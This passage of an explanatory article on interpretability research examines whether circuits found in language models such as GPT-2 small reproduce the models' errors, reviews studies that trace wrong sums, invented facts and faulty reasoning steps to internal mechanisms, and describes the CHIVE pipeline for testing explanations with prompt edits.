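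The three-step algorithm can never output "Courtney", so taken literally it implies that the model makes no errors. The circuit is made of the model's own heads and parameters, so it could still reproduce the model's mistakes, but the 87% figure doesn't show whether it does.

### Two kinds of agreement

For a prompt *x*, let *y*(*x*) be the correct answer, *m*(*x*) the full model's choice and *c*(*x*) the circuit's choice, where each choice is the candidate with the highest logit. Zhang and colleagues define the error set as

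*E* = {*x* : *m*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*)},

and the two scores introduced earlier as

correct agreement = P(*c*(*x*) = *m*(*x*), given that *x* is not in *E*),

error agreement = P(*c*(*x*) = *m*(*x*), given that *x* is in *E*).

The gap is correct agreement minus error agreement.

The usual faithfulness score compares averages instead. Let *D* be the average logit of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. Then

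faithfulness = (*D* of the circuit − *D* of the empty circuit) / (*D* of the full model − *D* of the empty circuit),

where the empty circuit is the model with all the components under study ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer by as much as the model does on average.

Rare errors barely affect this average. Suppose a model errs on 0.9% of prompts, each time scoring the wrong name 0.5 higher than the right one, while a circuit scores the right name 0.5 higher on those same prompts. The circuit's error agreement is zero, but *D* moves by only 0.009, which is negligible next to an average of 3.56.

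The error set also depends on how researchers pose the task. Zhang and colleagues let GPT-2 small choose only between the two names in the sentence, and it chose the wrong one on 884 of 100,000 prompts. These errors leave out cases in which the model would write something other than either name. The model does worse when it can write any word. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for interpretability methods, reports 92% accuracy on its version of the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports 79.7% on 300 prompts, with the model failing on 42 of the 45 in which the object was "the keys".

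### What the circuits for GPT-2 small missed

Zhang and colleagues tested the published circuit and three that algorithms had found. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps each removal that barely changes the model's output. EAP-IG estimates the importance of every connection from gradients. Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off, all at once. These are the results under mean ablation:

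| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published (found by hand) | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The published circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956, yet it gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts where the model gives the wrong one. The Edge Pruning circuits reproduce the fewest errors. Their faithfulness is almost 1.5, which means that they favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does.

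Pooling all the prompts would have hidden this. A calculation from the paper's figures gives the published circuit's overall agreement:

(99,116 × 0.995 + 884 × 0.152) / 100,000 ≈ 98.8%.

A rule that always names the right person agrees with the model on all 99,116 of its right answers and none of its errors, for an overall agreement of 99.1%. This is higher than the published circuit's agreement, even though the rule contains no information about the network. The EAP-IG circuit's overall agreement is about 98.6%, slightly lower than the published circuit's, although it reproduces nearly three times as many of the model's errors.

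Small test sets make the problem worse. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports that the published circuit agreed with the model on 99.00% of 100 test prompts, in a comparison that included the model's mistakes. At the error rate above, 100 prompts would contain about one error, so the circuit could score 99% whether it reproduced every error or none.

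Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the published circuit matched GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched a million combinations of test sentences and replacement activations for those where the circuit and the model differed most. Many of these cases involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

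The three-step algorithm doesn't use the object, so if it fully explained the model's behavior, neither the kisses nor the keys should matter. But the 2024 search looked for prompts where the circuit's output differs from the model's, whether or not the model was right, so it couldn't show that the differences would be so concentrated on the model's errors.

### Other tasks and models

In the docstring task, a much smaller language model, with four layers, completes the documentation of a Python function. If a function's arguments include path, mode and limit, in that order, and the documentation has described path and mode, the next name should be limit. There are 14 candidate names, and the model was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts.

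The clearest exception in the study is a circuit found by EAP-IG. Under mean ablation, it reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors, while a random choice among the wrong answers would match the model's only one time in 13. An automated method can therefore find a circuit that captures many specific mistakes, though this one reproduced fewer of the right answers (65.6%).

A researcher relying on faithfulness, the usual score, would have rejected that circuit. It scored 0.651, while a circuit of eight heads that researchers had identified by hand scored 1.017. But the hand-identified circuit reproduced only 35.8% of the model's errors. It also agreed with the model less often overall, about 62% of the time compared with 67%, by a calculation like the one above.

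The other tests come from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark and use three 2024 models: Meta's Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Google's Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion). All three answered the harder questions in ARC, a school science test set. Llama and Gemma also answered the easier ones, and Llama did subtraction, which makes six settings. Zhang and colleagues left out two other tasks because the models made too few errors. Error rates ranged from 5.6% for Llama on subtraction to 46% for Qwen on the harder science questions.

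Here they ran EAP-IG at a series of sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. A full-sized circuit is the model itself, so it agrees perfectly, and the interesting results are at small sizes. Many of these circuits also reproduced right answers better than errors, but the gaps were generally smaller than on the indirect object task, and some had a less interesting explanation.

### Are errors too rare, or weighted too lightly?

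Algorithms that search for circuits usually average over a set of example prompts. All three algorithms were set up to match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes, but the model made errors on only 135 of the 13,000 examples in the indirect object task. A connection that matters only for errors would therefore contribute almost nothing to the average.

An experiment with mixed tasks makes this explanation plausible. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) gave EAP-IG an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. Circuits found separately for the two tasks barely worked on each other's prompts. A single circuit found from the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, similar to or better than the separate circuits' scores. So a method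 can find two mechanisms when its examples contain plenty of both.

The gap remained on harder science questions, where errors were common, which suggests that rarity isn't the whole explanation. Gemma got 430 of the 1,119 questions in the discovery set wrong (38.4%). On the test questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of Gemma's right answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

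Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the imbalance on the indirect object task in a separate set of ACDC runs. The table shows agreement under mean ablation.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples, equal weights | 98.7% | 9.3% |
| Same examples, with errors given half the total weight | 91.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 errors and 500 right answers | 91.4% | 44.2% |

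Error agreement rose at least fourfold, so the original weighting was part of the problem. But the circuits still missed most of the errors. At the natural error rate, giving errors half the weight reproduces about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts but loses about 7,600 right answers. The balanced set also contained more distinct errors, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of how common errors were.

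Rai and colleagues' circuits covered two tasks at once without a similar loss, but their faithfulness score is based on average logit differences, so it doesn't measure how many individual answers the mixed circuit reproduced.

### Are the errors just close calls?

A circuit may miss some errors only because the model barely preferred the wrong answer, and some measures exaggerate these misses. When researchers compute faithfulness separately for each prompt, they divide by the model's own logit difference, which may be close to zero. Miller and colleagues got values in the tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes high unfaithfulness on such prompts to the metric itself rather than to a major defect in the circuit.

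Counting matching answers avoids the division, but an answer is still harder to reproduce when the model's top two logits are close. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired errors with right answers so that the gap between the top two logits differed by at most 0.1 within each pair. They found partners for 805 of the 884 errors on the indirect object task.

| Circuit | Correct agreement, all right answers | Correct agreement, matched right answers | Error agreement, matched errors |
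|---|---|---|---|
| Published, indirect object task | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| EAP-IG, indirect object task | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| By hand, docstring task | 77.1% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| EAP-IG, docstring task | 65.6% | 56.7% | 69.4% |

The published circuit reproduced almost 95% of the close right answers but only 15% of the equally close errors, so closeness explains very little of its gap between right answers and errors. For the EAP-IG circuit on the same task, closeness explains about a third of the gap. On the docstring task, the EAP-IG circuit did even better on errors, relative to right answers, than it had before they were matched for closeness.

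Closeness mattered more on the science questions. On the harder ones, a circuit with 2% of Llama's connections reproduced 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of the matched right answers and 54.9% of the errors. The circuit reproduced close decisions poorly whether Llama was right or wrong. For Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained after matching, with circuits of 5% to 20% of the connections. Only 20 of Llama's 56 subtraction errors had a match, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

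The gap that remains after matching on the indirect object task could arise because the circuit omits some influences on the model's answer, without any special mechanism for making mistakes. GPT-2 small usually prefers the right name by a wide margin, so when it gets a prompt wrong, something unusual has outweighed that preference. If a circuit omits this influence, its answer moves back towards the right name. That flips a close error but only strengthens the preference on a close right answer. Matching can't remove this effect because it accounts for how close the two answers are but not for the direction in which a missing influence moves them. This explanation would also predict smaller gaps on tasks where the model errs often and has no strong lean towards the right answer, which is roughly the pattern in the results.

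Most of the errors that the published circuit fails to reproduce depend on something that varies from prompt to prompt, rather than on a constant bias towards the right name. To correct for such a bias, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed amount to the wrong name's logit in the circuit. On a fresh set of 26,000 prompts, this raised error agreement from 14.2% to 20.4% and lowered correct agreement from 99.3% to 98.9%. Restoring selected attention heads that the circuit had left out raised error agreement to 75.1% with the same drop in correct agreement.

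Larger corrections can reproduce more of the model's errors, but they also make the circuit get more answers wrong that the model gets right. Adjusting the circuit to make errors as often as the model doesn't consistently reproduce the model's particular errors either, because the circuit may fail on different prompts.

A correction helped in one benchmark setting, Qwen on the harder science questions. Adding a fitted constant to each answer option's score raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%, using a circuit with 2% of the connections. Much of that circuit's disagreement with the model evidently came from a bias towards some options.

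### How much depends on the ablation?

A circuit's answers depend partly on what replaces the rest of the model. Besides mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues tried resampling, which inserts activations from one other prompt, and optimal ablation, which inserts constants trained to make the circuit's output match the model's as closely as possible. Each cell in the table below shows correct agreement, then error agreement.

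| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, indirect object task | 99.5% / 15.2% | 91.2% / 40.6% | about 100% / 10.0% |
| By hand, docstring task | 77.1% / 35.8% | 47.2% / 38.9% | 81.6% / 42.5% |
| EAP-IG, docstring task | 65.6% / 69.4% | 66.3% / 66.3% | 89.9% / 60.0% |

The published circuit reproduces the model's errors least well under the ablation that was trained to match the model most closely. The training minimises the average mismatch over all prompts, and, as with the usual score, that average can look good even when the circuit does poorly on the prompts the model gets wrong.

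Most of the apparent improvement from resampling, to 40.6%, may be noise. With only two candidates, anything that makes a circuit err more often will also make it match more of the model's errors. Among the closely matched prompts, the circuit chose the wrong name on 40.0% of those the model got wrong and 28.7% of those it got right, so it was only modestly more likely to err where the model did. On the docstring task, resampling shrank the hand-built circuit's gap from 41 percentage points to 8, almost entirely because the circuit agreed with far fewer of the model's right answers.

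None of the three ablations is obviously the right one. Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit's faithfulness changed substantially with choices such as whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, and concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". The agreement scores also depend on such choices. Geng and colleagues got 99% for the published circuit by resampling the signals on individual connections, while the 91.2% in the table comes from Zhang and colleagues, who resampled the outputs of whole heads.

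Geng and colleagues argue that ablation can also lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit. The remaining parts receive unfamiliar inputs from the ablated ones, and a circuit may score well because it tolerates those inputs rather than because it resembles the model's normal computation. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and two related methods. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed with the model on fewer test answers. When they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected pairs of this kind, the ranking reversed in 96.

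They judged which circuit was better by agreement under resampling, which is itself an ablation. The result therefore shows that two reasonable measures often rank circuits differently, but it is less conclusive about which circuit is closer to the unablated model's behaviour. It does suggest that better search algorithms alone won't close the gap, since they would still be optimising a score that sometimes ranks the worse circuit higher.

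### What would a pass prove?

If a small circuit reproduced nearly all of a model's errors along with its right answers, its components and the chosen replacement values would be enough to generate the model's answers on prompts like those tested. That would be a strong result, especially with many candidates to choose from. It would rule out the explanation that the model simply does the task properly and give researchers a much smaller system in which to look for the cause of an error.

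Passing the test would not prove that the model normally produces its errors that way, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. The circuit could still omit a redundant pathway, as in the earlier two-component example. Higher agreement also calls for caution because adding a constant to Qwen's output raised error agreement by 24 percentage points, even though the constant was not a component found in the network. The circuit's size matters too, because including more of the model can always improve agreement.

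Whether a circuit needs to reproduce the model's errors depends on what the circuit is for. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, and they defined a faithful circuit as one that does the task as well as the whole model. Someone defending their circuit could argue that the model isn't doing the task when it makes a mistake, so an explanation of how it does the task needn't cover its mistakes.

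Zhang and colleagues reply that a circuit is a proposed account of the model's behaviour, which includes its mistakes. They accept that a circuit that answers correctly where the model fails may have captured useful computation, but such a circuit can't be used to diagnose the failure. They conclude that the test applies only to circuits meant to explain how a model behaves.

This seems right, and it limits the defence more than it might appear to. In these experiments, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning were all used to find circuits that match the model's output, right or wrong, so a circuit that misses an error fails by that standard. The defence fits the published circuit better, though even that circuit includes the negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely.

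Mueller and colleagues had already separated the two aims in 2025. One of their benchmark's scores rewards circuits that do the task well, and the other rewards circuits whose performance is close to the full model's, whether or not the model's behaviour is desirable. The second score also relies on average logit differences, so it is not a clear test of whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors. On the harder science questions, the circuits for Gemma had a distance of 0.055 from the model, where 0 is perfect. About 95% of the weight in that score goes to circuits with more than 5% of the connections, so it barely reflects the smaller circuits, which are the ones that might explain the model's behaviour. A separate part of the benchmark, which tests methods for finding individual concepts inside a model, excludes every example the model gets wrong.

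An account of how a model succeeds can still help predict where it will fail. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should make it choose the wrong one. When they added a sentence that repeated the indirect object, which is the right answer, the model ranked the wrong name above it 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, this happened 0.4% of the time. They acknowledge that people could have found these sentences without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

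## Which model errors have been traced to an internal mechanism?

After their test, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that the published circuit for GPT-2 small had left out and that would make it reproduce the missing errors. They then traced how those heads led to the wrong name. Other researchers have traced errors in larger models, including wrong sums, invented facts and faulty reasoning steps, but the strength of the evidence varies a lot.

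### Adding 63 rules to the circuit

The published circuit uses each of its 26 heads at one kind of position in the sentence, such as the last word or the second appearance of the repeated name. At all other positions, an average replaces the head's output. The search could restore the real output of any of the model's 144 heads at up to 25 kinds of position, which gave 3,574 possible additions. Each addition is a rule that applies to every prompt, such as "use this head's real output at the position of the right name".

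Zhang and colleagues ran the search on 42,584 prompts, 463 of which the model got wrong. At each step, they used gradients to rank the possible rules roughly, tried the best ones singly and in groups, and kept the combination with the highest score:

score = error agreement − 8 × excess loss − λ × added outputs.

The excess loss is any drop in correct agreement beyond 0.5 percentage points, and λ is a small penalty for each head output that the rules restore. The researchers then used separate prompts to discard rules that contributed little, leaving 63 rules.

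The final test used 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors.

| Circuit | Error agreement |
|---|---|
| Published circuit | 14.2% |
| Published circuit with a fixed bias towards the wrong name | 20.4% |
| Published circuit with random additions of matching structure | 17.3% to 41.3% (median 29.3%) |
| Published circuit with the 63 selected rules | 75.1% |

In the control, a typical set of random additions doubled the published circuit's error agreement, so about a quarter of the improvement from the selected rules could come simply from including more of the model. But even the best random set reproduced far fewer errors than the selected rules did.

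With the selected rules, the circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, which lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. The net gain was only 31 prompts out of 26,000, so the change would have been barely visible in overall agreement.

Correct agreement fell further on another 5,200 prompts, by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 that the search was meant to allow. At GPT-2 small's usual error rate, agreement would be lost on about 840 right answers per 100,000 prompts and gained on about 540 errors, if error agreement improved as much as before. The rules also helped less under resampling, where error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9%. But correct agreement also rose, from 91.4% to 97.7%, so the improvement doesn't depend on one form of ablation.

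### How GPT-2 small picks the wrong name

An attention head compares a "query" from its own position with a "key" at each earlier position, and copies most from the positions whose keys match best. In the published circuit, inhibition heads adjust the name movers' queries so that they don't copy the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 newly reproduced errors and found two ways this process goes wrong.

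The more common one involves the object of the sentence, such as "bone" in "Courtney gave a bone to". Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, which changes the inhibition heads' output. The name movers then attend more to the repeated name and copy it. Zhang and colleagues tested this account by patching only the change in the inhibition heads' output into the name movers' queries in the published circuit. The circuit then produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

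They also tested the object directly by making a copy of each prompt with the object replaced by "snack". They then replaced only the information that the added heads had taken from the object's position with the corresponding information from the copy. With this change, the extended circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test while holding the inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. For the other 39, the effect of the change must have reached the output by another route.

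This fits the earlier evidence that GPT-2 small fails on most prompts about "the keys" and that the published circuit behaves differently from the model on prompts about kisses and necklaces. But Zhang and colleagues didn't identify which property of an object causes the errors, so their account can't predict which objects will cause them.

The other mechanism begins in the first layer, where five restored heads change how the model represents the right name, and so change the keys that the name movers use to find it. The ordinary name movers then copy less from the right name, while the negative name movers attend to it more, which lowers its score. Patching in the changed keys at the right name's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, and patching keys at the other positions reproduced none.

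Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, which is 18 more than 137, at least 18 errors must appear under each of the two interventions when it is applied alone. Within the circuit, these errors have two sufficient causes, like the overdetermined error in the two-component example.

The 63 rules passed a test on errors that the search had not used. The two mechanisms have weaker support, because Zhang and colleagues identified and measured them on the same 137 errors. The extended circuit still misses a quarter of the 225 held-out errors.

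### Wrong sums from many partial rules

Arithmetic errors in larger models have been traced less completely. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". For each type of operation, Llama3-8B relies mainly on about 200 neurons in each of its 16 later layers. The paper classifies 91% of these neurons as implementing simple heuristics. For example, one neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The model usually answers correctly because many such neurons each slightly raise the right answer's score.

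The evidence for this account of correct answers is fairly strong. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. But they had found the circuit using only prompts the model answered correctly, so the model's errors needed a separate analysis.

To explain the failures, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. The sums that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, which counts against the explanation that too few heuristics applied to them. However, the neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly lower for these sums, and the researchers concluded that this weak support is the main reason for the failures.

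This describes the errors more than it explains them. Whenever a model is wrong, some other answer has outscored the right one, so weak support for the right answer is unsurprising. The analysis didn't measure support for the wrong number the model gave, so it can't explain why the model chose that number. It also didn't include an intervention on the errors, and a slight difference between two averages is weak evidence about any single mistake.

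*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examines why models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters make errors on a simple coding task, closing the right number of brackets. Some components favoured the right answer across a wide range of inputs, while less reliable ones favoured wrong answers. The models made errors when the less reliable components dominated. A steering method based on this account raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100%.

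### Why models accept wrong sums

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, used a mechanism to predict a kind of error before testing for it. They asked four models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, to judge whether worked solutions to problems about adding two single-digit numbers were valid.

In the initial experiments, each faulty solution contained two numbers that disagreed, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Models had to reject the faulty solution and accept a matching sound one, and their average accuracy ranged from 59% to 99%. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the circuit responsible, using only the cases that the models got right. The circuit included "consistency heads", attention heads that respond to whether the digits in the sum match the digits in the final answer.

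If models rely on this comparison, they should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four models tested missed most of these consistent errors, with accuracies of 3%, 12%, 12% and 41%, even though they could complete the same sums correctly every time.

Two interventions supported the explanation:

- **Changing the consistency heads.** Bertolazzi and colleagues gave between two and six of these heads the attention patterns they have when the numbers disagree. The models then caught many more consistent errors, whereas the same change to randomly chosen heads served as a control and had much less effect. The experimenters also multiplied the patterns by more than three, so this shows that the heads can control the answer, but not that they normally have so much influence.
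- **Supplying the right sum earlier.** Probes could generally read the right sum only from the later layers, after the middle layers had already compared the numbers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, adding activations from layer 22 to layer 1 raised accuracy on consistent errors by around 81 percentage points. It had little effect on errors that the model already caught. Two of the other three models also improved significantly.

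Phi-3-Mini was the only model in which probes had much success at reading the correct sum from the middle layers, and it was also the best at detecting consistent errors. This fits the explanation especially well, though it comes from only four models.

The test covers an entire class of errors, none of which were used to find the circuit. But it is narrow, because the experimenters wrote the wrong sums themselves from eight sentence templates. The results therefore don't show how often models make this mistake when checking their own work.

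### Invented facts about familiar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined cases in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku invented facts. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model contribute to a single output. The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does to its input instead of reconstructing its activations. An attribution graph therefore describes an approximate copy of the model, so researchers have to check it by intervening on the model itself.

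When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude answers that it can't find a record of him. The graph for this answer shows a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group, and Claude answers "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Claude made up an answer about which sport he plays.

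This suggests that a natural error could arise when Claude recognises a name, and so suppresses the "can't answer" features, but doesn't have the fact it needs. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

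The features came from a different question, so this tests them on a new error, but only one. The account explains why Claude answered at all, but not why it chose that paper. Some interventions failed. For example, activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Most of the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

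Claude may have chosen the wrong paper without any separate faulty mechanism. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* that a model's internal states reflect how it recalls knowledge, not whether the result is true. Karpathy is known for work on deep learning, and Claude named a famous paper in that field. The same kind of association would often lead to a right answer. If the error arose this way, an explanation would have to show which fact was missing or which association was too strong.

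### Detecting wrong steps from attribution graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for patterns across many attribution graphs instead of interpreting one at a time. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems step by step and built a graph for each step. They then trained a classifier to use summary statistics of each graph, such as how many features were active and how strongly, to predict whether the step was wrong.

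The table shows AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Steps that were wrong | AUROC from graphs | AUROC of the best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| School maths word problems | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% |

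The graphs contain information about errors, but even the best result would be hard to use. When the classifier is set to catch 95% of the wrong steps in arithmetic, it also flags 37% of the correct ones. Because wrong steps are rare, about 97% of its warnings would be false alarms.

The patterns also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on word problems, and one trained on word problems scored 45.8% on Boolean logic, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together worked much better. The classifiers seem to learn what errors look like in each task rather than a general sign of faulty reasoning.

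Zhao and colleagues normally built each graph at the end of a step, when the model had already written the mistake, so the graph may reflect the consequences of an error as well as its cause. Graphs built before the step still gave an AUROC of 86.0% in arithmetic, which means that much of the information exists before the error appears. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) had similarly reported that, in smaller models trained on artificial maths problems, probes could identify some mistakes before the first step of a solution.

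Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct individual errors, because predicting an error does not reveal its mechanism. In one case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After adding 5 and 9, it multiplied 14 by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. Setting that feature to zero made the model add 7 first and reach the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

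These two repairs show that the features influenced those two errors, but not what share of errors has a similar cause. The multiplication feature was in the last layer, where suppressing it is close to blocking multiplication directly. The graph helped locate the premature multiplication, but it is still unclear why the feature became active too early.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) extended the comparison of graphs to systems that retrieve documents before answering. It found that right answers had deeper graphs, with influence spread more evenly across the evidence. This is a correlation, and it could arise because a model may process harder questions differently and also get more of them wrong. Even a very accurate internal signal may not lead to a repair. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu and colleagues (2026) report probes that separated hazardous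 from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but four intervention methods corrected at best a minority of the model's errors.

### Is an explanation with dozens of extra parts still an explanation?

The traces differ in what they cover and how far researchers tested them on new errors.

| Error | What researchers changed inside the model or circuit | Errors covered | Test on errors not used to find the trace |
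|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small picks the wrong name | Attention heads, and the name movers' queries and keys | 75.1% of 225 reproduced; 120 and 35 of 137 traced to the two mechanisms | Yes for the added heads, but not separately for the mechanisms |
| Llama3-8B gets a sum wrong | Nothing in the analysis of errors | No share measured | A comparison of averages on 50 errors |
| Four small models accept a wrong sum | Two to six attention heads, and early-layer activations | About 81 percentage points more pairs classified correctly in one model | Yes, on a new class of error |
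| Claude 3.5 Haiku invents a fact | Known-answer features | One natural error | Yes, on that error |
| Llama 3.1 8B takes a wrong reasoning step | Single features | Two repaired errors | Yes for detection, but not for a general mechanism |

The 63 rules more than triple the number of parts in the published circuit, from 26 to 89. Adding parts until a circuit behaves like the model may not explain the model's errors, since the full model reproduces them all. The controls partly address this concern. Random additions of matching structure did much worse, and the selected rules worked on errors that the search had not seen. The 89 parts are also only about 2.5% of the available head-and-position combinations, although the circuit keeps all the model's feed-forward layers as well.

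Still, the useful explanation of why GPT-2 small output "Courtney" is the short claim that information about the object can weaken the suppression of the repeated name, not a list of 63 rules. The number of parts matters less than whether researchers can describe what the parts do together and use that description to predict something new. Nikankin and colleagues' account involves 3,200 neurons for each operation and is easy to summarise, but it doesn't predict which sums the model will get wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues' account is equally short and predicted a class of errors that the models then made.

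By this standard, the account of GPT-2 small's errors is a partial explanation, because it identifies where to intervene but not which sentences will cause errors. One way to improve it would be to measure how much different object words change the inhibition heads' output in one set of sentences, then use those measurements to predict errors in another. Accurate predictions would show that the mechanism applies beyond the 137 errors used to find it.

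Some errors may not have a short explanation, even if researchers find every component involved. GPT-2 small could get one sentence wrong because of a single strong influence and another because a dozen weak influences happen to favor the same wrong answer. A long list of components might accurately describe the cause of the second error, but it would do little to help predict the next one.

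## Do tools that read activations help predict what would prevent an error?

Few investigators have time to trace a circuit for every error. Some interpretability tools instead describe a model's activations in words, and Anthropic often uses such tools when it assesses new models. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools that read activations help an investigator predict which prompt changes would stop a model's odd behaviour. Investigators with the tools did no better than those who only read the conversation.

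### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

The test relies on counterfactual simulatability, the idea that a good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model does on an edited input. The idea is older, but *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to free-form text explanations. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that "all birds can fly". A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader.

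Chen and colleagues took the edited questions for which an explanation implies an answer and computed

precision = (questions on which the model gives the implied answer) / (all these questions).

On yes/no questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4 once answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

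The measure can detect bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01).

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extended the approach to longer outputs. Explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries but left much more room for improvement on medical suggestions.

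### How CHIVE looks for causes

An explanation of an error should predict which edits would prevent it and which would make no difference. To test this, researchers need many errors along with experiments on their causes. Most earlier work planted a hint in the prompt, so there was only one cause to find. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), to study behaviour that arises on ordinary prompts. It has four steps:

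1. Sample. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each.
2. Screen. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour.
3. Investigate. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. It tries about 10 to 15 edits, including some that test rival explanations.
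4. Verify. An AI judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the pipeline keeps investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

Each investigation costs about $1.90. Some of the behaviours are errors, and others are strange choices, such as turning a light comedy into a story of psychological decline.

The earlier example of Gemma-3-27B misreading a function, randomNum, came from CHIVE. Gemma usually traced the function's arithmetic correctly and then gave a range that stopped at or near "max", although adding "min" can take the result beyond it. The investigator's other edits narrow down the cause:

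| Change to the prompt | Responses that misstated the range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename max and min to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only max, to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only min, to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

Changing either name prevents most of the errors, so the error depends on the two names together. This resembles the version of the two-component example where each component is necessary and neither is sufficient. The surrounding code doesn't matter, and even a comment explaining the arithmetic barely reduces the errors.

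### From experiments to true and false claims

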